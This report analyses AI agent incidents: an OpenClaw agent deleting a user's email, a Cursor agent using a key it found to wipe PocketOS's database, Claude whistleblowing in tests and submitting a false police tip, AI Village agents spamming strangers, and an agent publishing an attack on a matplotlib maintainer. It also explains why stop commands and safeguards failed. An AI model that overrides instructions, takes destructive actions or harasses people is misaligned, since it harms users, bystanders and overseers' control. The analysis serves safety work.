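A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so each email the agent reads takes up space in every later prompt.

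When the context window is nearly full, the harness compacts the session by having a model summarize the older part and replacing the original text with the summary. According to OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026), in a version dated two days after Yue's posts, compaction starts when the session exceeds the context window minus a reserve, or when the model rejects a prompt as too long. The default reserve was 20,000 tokens. Roughly the most recent 20,000 tokens stayed word for word.

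An example with numbers shows the effect on an instruction. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and compaction is due above 180,000. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, a figure from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which illustrates a Claude Code session. The other numbers are invented. Yue's instruction takes 25 tokens, the earlier conversation takes 15,775, and each email takes 400. The agent reads emails in batches of 20, so each batch adds 8,000 tokens.

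| Point in the session | System prompt | Earlier conversation | Instruction to wait | Emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue sends the instruction | 4,200 | 15,775 | 25 | 0 | 20,000 |
| After 20 batches | 4,200 | 15,775 | 25 | 160,000 | 180,000 |
| After 21 batches | 4,200 | 15,775 | 25 | 168,000 | 188,000 |
| After compaction | 4,200 | 2,000 (summary) | 0, unless the summary repeats it | 20,000 | 26,200 |

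The 21st batch takes the session over the limit. The harness keeps the system prompt and the last 50 emails, and replaces the remaining 163,800 tokens with a 2,000-token summary. The instruction to wait was one of the oldest things in the session, so it stays in context only if the summary repeats it. The summary "the user is clearing old email from several accounts; the agent has listed what to keep" would be a fair description of the session, but an agent continuing from it would have no reason to wait. Yue had asked for archiving in the other accounts, which would make it easier for a summary to blend the instructions for different accounts.

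With a test inbox of 50 emails, the same session would reach only 40,000 tokens, so compaction would never start and the agent would see the instruction at every step. Weeks of successful trials on such an inbox would not show what happens at 180,000 tokens. A larger context window would only delay the failure. With a million tokens, compaction in this example would begin after about 2,400 emails.

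OpenClaw had a precaution against this kind of loss. By default, it gave the agent a hidden turn shortly before compaction to write important notes to disk. But the model decided what was important, so the precaution didn't help if the model left out the instruction to wait.

Yue had put the rule only in the chat, not in a file that the harness loads into every prompt. The agent later recorded the rule in MEMORY.md, which, according to Tom's Hardware, survives compaction.

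### How far the evidence supports Yue's diagnosis

The diagnosis is Yue's own, and nobody outside has confirmed it. Compaction does work the way she described, and it would explain why the agent behaved well in a small inbox and badly in a large one. Yue may also have seen the compaction happen, because her screenshot is full of the agent's commands. OpenClaw generally shows commands in the chat only in its verbose mode or a similar one, and the verbose mode also announces when a compaction is complete.

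The difference in size is weak evidence, though, because long sessions also go wrong for other reasons. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If errors at each step are independent, such a system finishes 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. An agent takes many more steps in a large inbox than in a test inbox, so it has more chances to ignore an instruction that is still in its context window.

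OpenClaw reads standing instructions from text files on the user's machine, and another user on X suggested that Yue's files had included instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find before the incident. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote. The loss of the instruction to wait explains why the agent no longer held back, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent would delete emails en masse when the remaining request was for suggestions. A leftover instruction to be proactive might explain that. The two explanations could both be true.

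The agent's apology does not show which explanation is correct. Yue's question apparently mentioned the order to wait, so the agent could admit to breaking it even if the order had not been in its context window during the deletions.

The summary would nearly settle the matter. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the full history stays on disk and that the harness saves each summary in the session's transcript. If the summary left out the order to wait, Yue was right that it was lost. Otherwise, the agent still had the order when it deleted the emails. The posts and news reports quote the chat but not the summary.

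OpenClaw has since made compaction more careful. According to its *Compaction behavior and settings*, the default safeguards now check each summary for unanswered requests and exact identifiers, have the model try again if something is missing, and warn the user if the result is still poor. This check might have missed Yue's instruction to wait, because a standing instruction isn't obviously an unanswered request.

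### Why the stop messages had no effect

The agent probably kept deleting because the model did not receive the messages from the phone in time. Compaction cannot explain it, because the messages were new and compaction keeps recent messages word for word.

OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each session. A run is all the steps the agent takes before it hands back control. A copy of OpenClaw's earlier documentation in a project called openskynet gives the default setting as "collect", which means that the harness held any messages sent during a run until it ended and then delivered them together. If Yue's installation used that setting, the agent would not have received "Do not do that" until the run that was deleting the emails had ended. The screenshot is consistent with this, since even Yue's simple question at 6:00 pm was followed by more commands and no answer.

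By May 2026 the default was "steer", according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. Under this setting the harness passes a new message to the model after the current commands finish and before the model chooses the next ones. This is much better, but an ordinary message still doesn't interrupt a running command, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. A single command can delete hundreds of emails in a loop, and the model would read an order to stop only after the loop finished. Even then, stopping would depend on how the model responded to the message.

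The Gateway could also cancel a run itself, without involving the model, if the user's whole message was a recognised stop word. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the program's code, shows that before the change the harness recognised six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. It also accepted the command "/stop". It ignored capitalisation but otherwise required an exact match, so "Stop don't do anything", "STOP OPENCLAW" and "Do not do that" didn't count. Plain "stop" would probably have ended the run, as other users told Yue afterwards, but "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

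Exact matching keeps an agent from halting at messages such as "stop including newsletters in the summary". But somebody watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember which wording the program accepts, and the chat gave Yue no sign that the harness had treated her orders as ordinary conversation.

OpenClaw's developers changed its list of stop phrases almost at once. The first version of the change added two of Yue's three messages, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but still treated the third, "do not do that", as ordinary text. The notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) include the third message, stop words in other languages, and a tolerance for trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". A stop phrase must still make up the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*,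 so by default it would go to the model as an ordinary message.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Her trial had tested whether the agent would wait for approval in a small inbox, but apparently not whether she could stop it from her phone once it was running. Shutting down the processes worked because it ended the harness. Read-only access to the personal inbox would have protected the emails from the start and would have been enough for the agent to suggest deletions.

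## A coding agent uses a key it found and deletes PocketOS's data (April 2026)

At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, a coding agent deleted the live database with an access key that nobody had given it. For its ordinary work, the company used Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, which it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April 2026 the agent sent Railway a single command. Within about nine seconds the database was gone and PocketOS could no longer reach its recent backups. Railway recovered the data two days later.

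### From a login problem to a deletion

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the day after the deletion, before he had the data back. Railway replied on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations there. The two accounts differ on blame but agree on most of the events.

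According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a "credential mismatch", which usually means that one program is using a password or key that another does not accept. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space where a database keeps its files. Developers do sometimes wipe a test database to clear this kind of problem, which may be where the idea came from. The agent needed a Railway key to delete the volume, so it searched for one, found it in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the volume, which held the live data.

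When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. "I decided to do it on my own," it wrote, adding that it should have asked first. This explanation is plausible, but it is no better as evidence than the one Replit's agent gave Lemkin. If the explanation is right, the deletion had two of the causes that Anthropic lists for dangerous actions. The agent was overeager in using a key it happened to find, and it made an honest mistake in taking live data for a test copy.

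Even a deletion confined to staging would have been an unrequested action, since a routine task there does not imply destroying a volume. Crane has not published the request, so readers cannot compare its wording with the result, as they could with Fowler's egg request. Railway could check the command and the key against its own records, but Crane is the only source for the task, the mismatch and the unrelated file.

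The agent also quoted a rule from its standing instructions never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, although its purpose plainly did. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) leaves out the word "git" and so describes a general ban on destructive actions. Crane writes that the rules the agent cited match both Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, so broader wording may have existed elsewhere in the instructions.

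### Whose key it was

Some later versions of the story differ from these accounts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, used it to delete the database, and then found and deleted the backups. But the command that Crane published, which Abdelwahab also reproduces, went to Railway. Crane had created the key himself to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that a customer's AI had been "granted" a key with full permissions. By Crane's account, the agent found the key by searching, and nobody had granted it.

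An access key, which Railway calls a token, is a long string of characters that a program sends with a command in place of a username and password. The server checks what the key permits, but not who sent it or why the owner created it. Anyone with a copy can therefore do everything the key allows.

Crane had only domains in mind when he created the key, but the permissions that Railway attached to it covered his whole account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered several levels of access:

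- An account token reaches everything in the account, across every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace, a group of related projects.
- A project token reaches one project, and its owner can limit it to a single environment, such as staging.
- A fourth method lets outside apps act for a user with permissions that the user has specifically approved.

Crane complained in his post that Railway's keys could not be limited by environment or resource, and that every one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab's list contradicts this, since a project token limited to staging could not have touched the live volume. But the list does not fully answer the complaint, because every level on it except the method for outside apps limits where a key works, not which actions it allows. To manage the web addresses of his live service, Crane would probably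 still have needed a key that worked on the live environment, and that key could apparently have deleted the live volume too.

Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane writes that he did not know the key could delete anything and would never have stored it if he had. PocketOS had separate environments, which Replit's users lacked in July 2025, but an account-wide key works in all of them, so the separation gave no protection once the agent had the key.

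### Why the backups went too

Railway let customers schedule backups of a volume. Crane writes that Railway stored these backups inside the volume itself, and quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. Such backups let the owner restore an earlier version after a mistaken change to the data, but they don't help when the whole volume is deleted. The command the agent used to delete the volume also removed the backups from the customer's view.

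Abdelwahab describes the loss a little differently. The command set off a cascading delete, which also removes anything attached to the deleted item, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who have not scheduled backups. The two accounts are compatible from PocketOS's side, since Crane could see no recent backup and could not restore one, while Railway still held a copy. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

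Railway waited 48 hours before permanently removing a volume deleted through its dashboard, so the deletion would have been much easier to reverse if a person had made it there. The agent used Railway's API, through which programs send commands to the service, and API deletions took effect at once. When Crane alerted Cooper on X, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Railway had documented the behaviour. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted the API documentation to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, and explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

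Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer made nearly the same mistake through the same channel. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes deleting one of two conflicting volumes to get a database running again, and picking the wrong one. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging while an agent often does not. That may be true on average, but this customer's account does not mention an agent.

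### What PocketOS got back

For most of a weekend the loss looked permanent. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every later booking and sign-up. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

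According to Leib, Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes after they made contact. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes on the Friday, so PocketOS's customers waited much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Many reports still state that three months of records were lost, but those records were missing only from the backup Crane used in the meantime.

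### Who decided what

The loss required a series of decisions by different parties, and several of them could have prevented it or made it easy to reverse.

| Who | Decision | Likely effect of deciding otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Deleted a volume to fix a login problem without asking | Crane could have refused |
| Model | Used a key from an unrelated file | The agent would have had no means of deleting the volume |
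| Model | Did not check which data the volume held | A check might have revealed the live database |
| Cursor, perhaps through settings PocketOS had chosen | Ran the command without a person's approval | Somebody might have noticed the deletion in the command |
| Railway | Carried out API deletions immediately | PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it |
| Railway | Removed the backups along with the volume | Crane could have restored recent data himself |
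| Railway | Did not make a key's reach clear when a user created it | Crane might have chosen a narrower key |
| PocketOS | Left the key in a file that the agent could read | The agent would not have found it |
| PocketOS | Kept no recent copy outside Railway | The outage would have been shorter |

Cursor's responsibility is the hardest to judge because Crane's post does not include the approval settings that were in force. The post quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails", which can stop commands that would alter or destroy live systems. PocketOS shares some of that responsibility if it had let the agent run commands unattended. The command would also have been easy to miss because it was a web request, which developers send constantly, and only the text inside it mentioned a deletion.

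Crane writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that limits belong in the systems that carry out commands. The failure of Lemkin's code freeze had already suggested this. A 48-hour delay works the same way whether a careless model, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen key issues the command.

### The positions of the four companies

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He stressed that PocketOS had paid for the most capable model and written explicit safety rules into its project, as the suppliers recommend. He also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee later admitted to a critical bug. Crane wanted hosting companies to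 require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, offer keys limited to particular actions, store backups separately from the original data, and publish how quickly they can recover it. He consulted lawyers and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. He wrote much less about PocketOS's own choices, especially its failure to keep an outside copy of its data, which would have spared its customers most of the weekend's disruption.

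Crane's tone changed once the data was back. He praised Cooper for stepping in quickly and told Leib that he remained "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. "I thought we were protected," he said.

Railway maintained that its API had done what it always did with a valid key. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" and said it had used a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point to which Railway had never added its deletion delay. Abdelwahab was more willing to admit fault. Railway changed the API so that all deletions, including those of backups, wait 48 hours, and promised to make clearer what each key can access. The delay appears to work as intended. A later customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions through the API had no effect, and learned that the volume was still in its 48-hour waiting period.

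Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived keys and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. He wrote that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" there because the agent has only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs. The connection also does not protect users whose agents find an old key in a file.

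In the days after the deletion, neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have explained its part in it. Leib asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Their silence may have added to confusion about which company makes which product. Cursor was a separate company that offered Anthropic's model to its customers, but Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib at one point calls it Railway's editor.

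Three later deletions made headlines in 2026, but two are poorly documented. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in September. In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost an edited reality series and blamed human error, not an agent, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* adds that Dropbox still had the files.

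## Messages to strangers: thank-you emails (2025) and a false police tip (2026)

Lemkin, Yue and Crane had chosen to use the agents that deleted their data, but an agent with an email account or a web browser can also affect people who never chose to use it. In December 2025, agents in a public experiment sent hundreds of unwanted thank-you emails, some to famous programmers. In July 2026, a model in a company test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had seen models write to outsiders in its own tests more than a year before the tip.

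### Reports from a simulated company

The warning came in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic wrote that the model would "frequently take very bold action" when its users were involved in egregious wrongdoing, it had access to a command line, and its system prompt contained something like "take initiative". This could mean locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to the media and law enforcement.

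*Uh-Oh*, a post on the corporate compliance blog Radical Compliance, describes one of the tests. Claude worked as an information management assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company, and the testers gave it data that suggested fraud in a clinical trial's safety results. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model notified the US drug regulator FDA, the financial regulator SEC and a newsroom, with detailed documentation.

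The Decoder calls the prompts vague. They were vague about what to do, but the system prompt described the attitude Claude should take, telling it to "act boldly in service of your values, including integrity, transparency" and more in that vein. An employee given that instruction might well conclude that reporting the fraud was part of the job, though perhaps not to a newsroom. The prompt gave the model some permission to act on its own judgement, and the model chose the action and the recipients. The emails are therefore a doubtful example of an unrequested action, since the operator's standing instructions count towards the authorised scope.

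Anthropic stressed that the behaviour had appeared only in tests with expansive tool access and special instructions emphasising initiative. In *Claude 4 You* on thezvi, Mowshowitz also thought it took "the proper provocations", such as telling the model to fabricate data for a drug study. The model could not have emailed anybody without tools, but how much the instructions added is harder to judge without the same test under a neutral prompt. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had behaved this way too, though less readily. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* attributes the behaviour to training that teaches the models to avoid wrongdoing.

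The special instructions were not very unusual, however. By February 2026 Yue was searching the files of an ordinary consumer agent for instructions to "be proactive". An operator could easily write such a line wanting only tidier code. The tests also favored the model in one respect, because the testers had planted the evidence of fraud. Odd trial data in a real company may have an innocent explanation, and a regulator would have to spend time finding it.

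According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Anthropic's researchers ran a later experiment in which the company was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with the leadership. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop, but it continued to raise the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Claude's actions here are easier to call unrequested than the emails from the pharmaceutical company, because someone in charge had told it to stop. In a set of case studies from the same month, Anthropic lists "steering a human coworker" among the ways a model can pursue its own motivation against a user's instructions. The Bureau points out that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about what they can prove. The lead researcher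 answered that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

### A week of kindness

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies pursue open-ended goals, each on its own computer, while anyone can watch. It most resembles a test, but the agents had working Gmail accounts and wrote to real people.

According to the organisers' own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they set the goal on 22 December for the whole week, although Gizmodo's *Legendary dev loses his mind* treats it as a goal for 25 December. The opening message, signed "adam", told the ten agents to "collectively do as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". The acts were to benefit a variety of humans, and each counted only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated. The message also advised the agents to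 pursue many different directions rather than cluster on one.

Several agents sent thank-you emails, though the message had not mentioned email. On the first day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 to software developers and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. Claude Sonnet wrote to craft bloggers. Haiku then wrote to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind the models. Willison found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also sent a thank-you note, to the Carpentries, an educational charity.

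AI Digest puts the total at "hundreds" of emails. Its day-by-day narrative mentions 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether these figures are for Haiku alone or for all the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, so all of these counts are approximate. The narrative does not cover whether the emails were accurate, for example in how they described the recipients' work.

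The agents kept tracking spreadsheets and checked that the emails had gone out by waiting for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then looking in the Sent folder. But the organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient appreciated the act. The narrative records one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, from a chair-caning business in Canada, so by the organisers' rule the tally should have been about one instead of 157.

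Other recipients objected. Dan Abramov, a well-known developer, asked an agent to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." According to It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, received an email from a Claude agent. He responded with an obscene public post. AI Digest's narrative mentions Abramov's and van Rossum's complaints but not Pike's.

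On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. About half an hour later they also banned them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub, a site where many programmers share their work, because the agents had begun preparing contributions there instead. AI Digest presents both rules as instructions and mentions no technical block on the accounts. The agents complied and spent the rest of the day writing a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and building a web form through which people could ask for help. They requested approval to launch the form but did not receive it that day.

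Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of observing how agents approach open-ended goals. Being kind to a variety of humans more or less requires contacting strangers, so the organisers had little reason to object to that. They had also asked for as many acts as possible, and email is the easiest way for an agent to produce a large number. However, the agents ignored the condition that would have slowed them down.

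### A witness who did not exist

On 18 July 2026, at about 11:30 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model was taking part in an automated test at Anthropic. Its task, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages was about a real killing and had a form for submitting tips.

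The message said that the writer might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area around" a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's observation that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied.

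Anthropic had given the model a list of prohibitions, which Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reproduces.

| The model was never to | Did the tip break the rule? |
|---|---|
| Log in | No |
| Create accounts | No |
| Enter personal data | Apparently not, as the name and contact fields were blank |
| Make purchases | No |
| Submit anything destructive | Depends on the meaning of "destructive" |

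Submitting forms was not on the list, and Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The last rule suggests that other submissions were acceptable. In computing, "destructive" usually describes an action that deletes or overwrites data, and the tip did neither. A false sighting can do a lot of damage in a murder investigation, but a model would have to consider who reads the form to recognise that. The rule against personal data may have made things slightly worse, if it is the reason the tip was anonymous.

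The tip was still outside the authorised scope. A request to carry out example tasks on web pages reasonably covers clicking, typing and perhaps sending a harmless form, but not giving the police false evidence. Anthropic classed the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits in its test instructions might have prevented some of the failures in its report, but adds that people give agents vague tasks every day in real use.

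Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", which is plausible. The model had to invent a task for each page and then perform it, and the obvious task on a page with a tip form is to fill in the form. The text also reads like a sample, since it lacks a description and includes a request for contact but no contact details. It would have been harmless on a practice copy of the site. But by Anthropic's account, the model used a live police form for an exercise, and an officer opening the message would have had no way of knowing that.

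Novaknown writes that Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "persistence", its word for working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be done as given. Fortune quotes the company as saying only that most of the behaviours in its report are forms of persistence. The word suits the report's other cases, in which Claude got around limits on data and tools, but it hardly fits the tip, because nothing on the police page blocked the model.

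### Eighty-one days without notice

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving what it considered lower-risk scenarios for last. According to the police, it stopped the automated test the day it found the tip and added a further check for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports, and met with them the next day. Anthropic published its report on 9 October, and the police issued a statement the same day.

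The police found the submission in their tip records after the meeting on 8 October, with the notification email still in a spam folder. They said nobody had reviewed the tip or sent it to the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it. They credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the harm, but said it was still serious that a model had submitted a made-up tip as if it came from someone who knew about a killing. They also said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

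They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes this as two months to report the incident, but the full delay was 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, then knew for nine more before telling the police. Anthropic said it notified them as soon as its technical review was complete. Novaknown fairly objects that the company knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down. Finding the full cause may take more than a week, but the police needed only the date, the case and the text of the message to find the tip and disregard it.

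### Forms sent by mistake

In a test related to the false tip, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form anyway, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". Here the instruction did cover submission, but the model misjudged which click was the last one. Many websites show a summary page before they accept a form and many do not, so an agent often cannot tell from the button alone whether a click will submit the form. OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask before the final step of a task depends on the same judgement. Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, who was not involved in the tests, called unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action".

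A larger batch went to the US State Department. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications after the intended practice environments failed to load. Novaknown, relaying other press reports, dates one application to May and 19 to August, and says the department processed none of them. The August forms therefore went out after Anthropic had started reviewing its old test records. Anthropic's report does not name the agencies, partly at their request.

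Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It notified each government agency and briefed the White House. According to Cross, a White House AI task force responded by demanding that companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". Anthropic also said it would change its training, and it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

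The description "minimal" is accurate for the Philadelphia tip, but Anthropic cannot take credit for that. Although the tip reached the police records, a spam filter caught the email, and the department does not act on tips without human review. If the email had reached the ordinary inbox, an officer might have spent time on a sighting that never happened, or taken an interest in somebody who lives on that street.

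### People who had not chosen the agent

The users who lost data had some means of controlling their agents. Lemkin declared a freeze and Yue ordered her agent to wait, though neither measure worked, and Crane could have created a key with narrower permissions. Each had also accepted some risk in return for the agent's work. Van Rossum and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to any risk, had no settings to change, and could not have known that an agent would write to them until it did.

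Strangers can protect themselves from agents' messages only with general measures, such as a spam filter or an unlisted address, and an agent may get past these. Claude Opus found a way to obtain email addresses that developers had hidden from everyone on their GitHub profiles. The organisers had not forbidden the agents to look for hidden addresses, so a test of whether the agents obeyed their instructions would not have revealed the problem.

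Strangers may also have nobody to complain to. Abramov and van Rossum could reply to the emails they received, and their complaints helped end the campaign. The Philadelphia tip gave no name or address and claimed to be from a human witness, so only the sender's own records could have shown what had happened. Anthropic took ten weeks to check them. By contrast, Fowler learned of the egg purchase within minutes from a credit card alert, and Crane was appealing to Railway within ten minutes of the deletion.

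A backup cannot reverse a message that somebody has read. Railway's 48-hour delay gave its customers time to cancel a deletion, and a delay before sending could give an operator time to cancel an email, but only if the operator checks outgoing messages. The stranger receiving the email cannot do this, so the controls have to be on the sender's side.

The AI Village's second set of instructions allowed agents to email only people who had written first. This rule relies on something the recipient has done, not on the agent's guess about what the recipient would like. It would not suit an assistant asked to get quotes from three plumbers, which needs to write to strangers. In that case, the user could approve each first message before it goes out, provided that the agent stops to ask, which Operator did not do before it bought Fowler's eggs.

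## An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code (February 2026)

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected its code. The attack accused him of prejudice on a public website, whereas the agents that wrote thank-you emails had only annoyed the people they contacted. Shambaugh had not set up the agent and did not know who had. Its operator came forward anonymously about six days later and denied ordering the attack. If the denial is true, the attack was an unrequested action. If it is false, the operator used the agent to harass Shambaugh.

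### A rejected change

Shambaugh is an unpaid maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. He told the story in four blog posts with the same title. In the first, which Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces, he writes that people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions that the volunteers were struggling to review, so the project already required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change.

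The task Rathbun chose was also meant for beginners. It carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had found the possible improvement, measured it and described the solution, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. He wanted a newcomer to learn on a real but low-risk job, with help from the maintainers.

The proposed change swapped one function that combines columns of numbers for a faster equivalent. According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent wrote a script to check where the swap was safe, changed three files and cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the proposal within hours, Hoodline (2026) reports. The agent quoted him as commenting that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

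The agent then looked up Shambaugh's earlier work on matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted speed improvements and picked out one of 25%. It wrote a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed proposal. The link was wrong at first, so the agent deleted the comment and posted a corrected one.

The post argued that Shambaugh had turned down a 36% speedup, bigger than his own 25% one, out of ego and fear of competition, and called this discrimination. It presented invented details as facts. The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used it to argue that he was "better than this". The comparison of speedups does not show his motives, because speed was not the reason he closed the proposal. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile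 and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the change from anybody.

The agent logged the rejection under "Obstacle encountered" and its own response under "Counterattack". The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

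Shambaugh replied on GitHub that the post was "a wholly inappropriate response" to a closed proposal. He wrote that personal attacks would normally have earned an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. The agent published an apology within about two days, but it left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

### What the operator had asked for

The fourth post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, contains a statement in which the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was an installation of OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's emails twelve days after the attack. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it had no access to the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several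 companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

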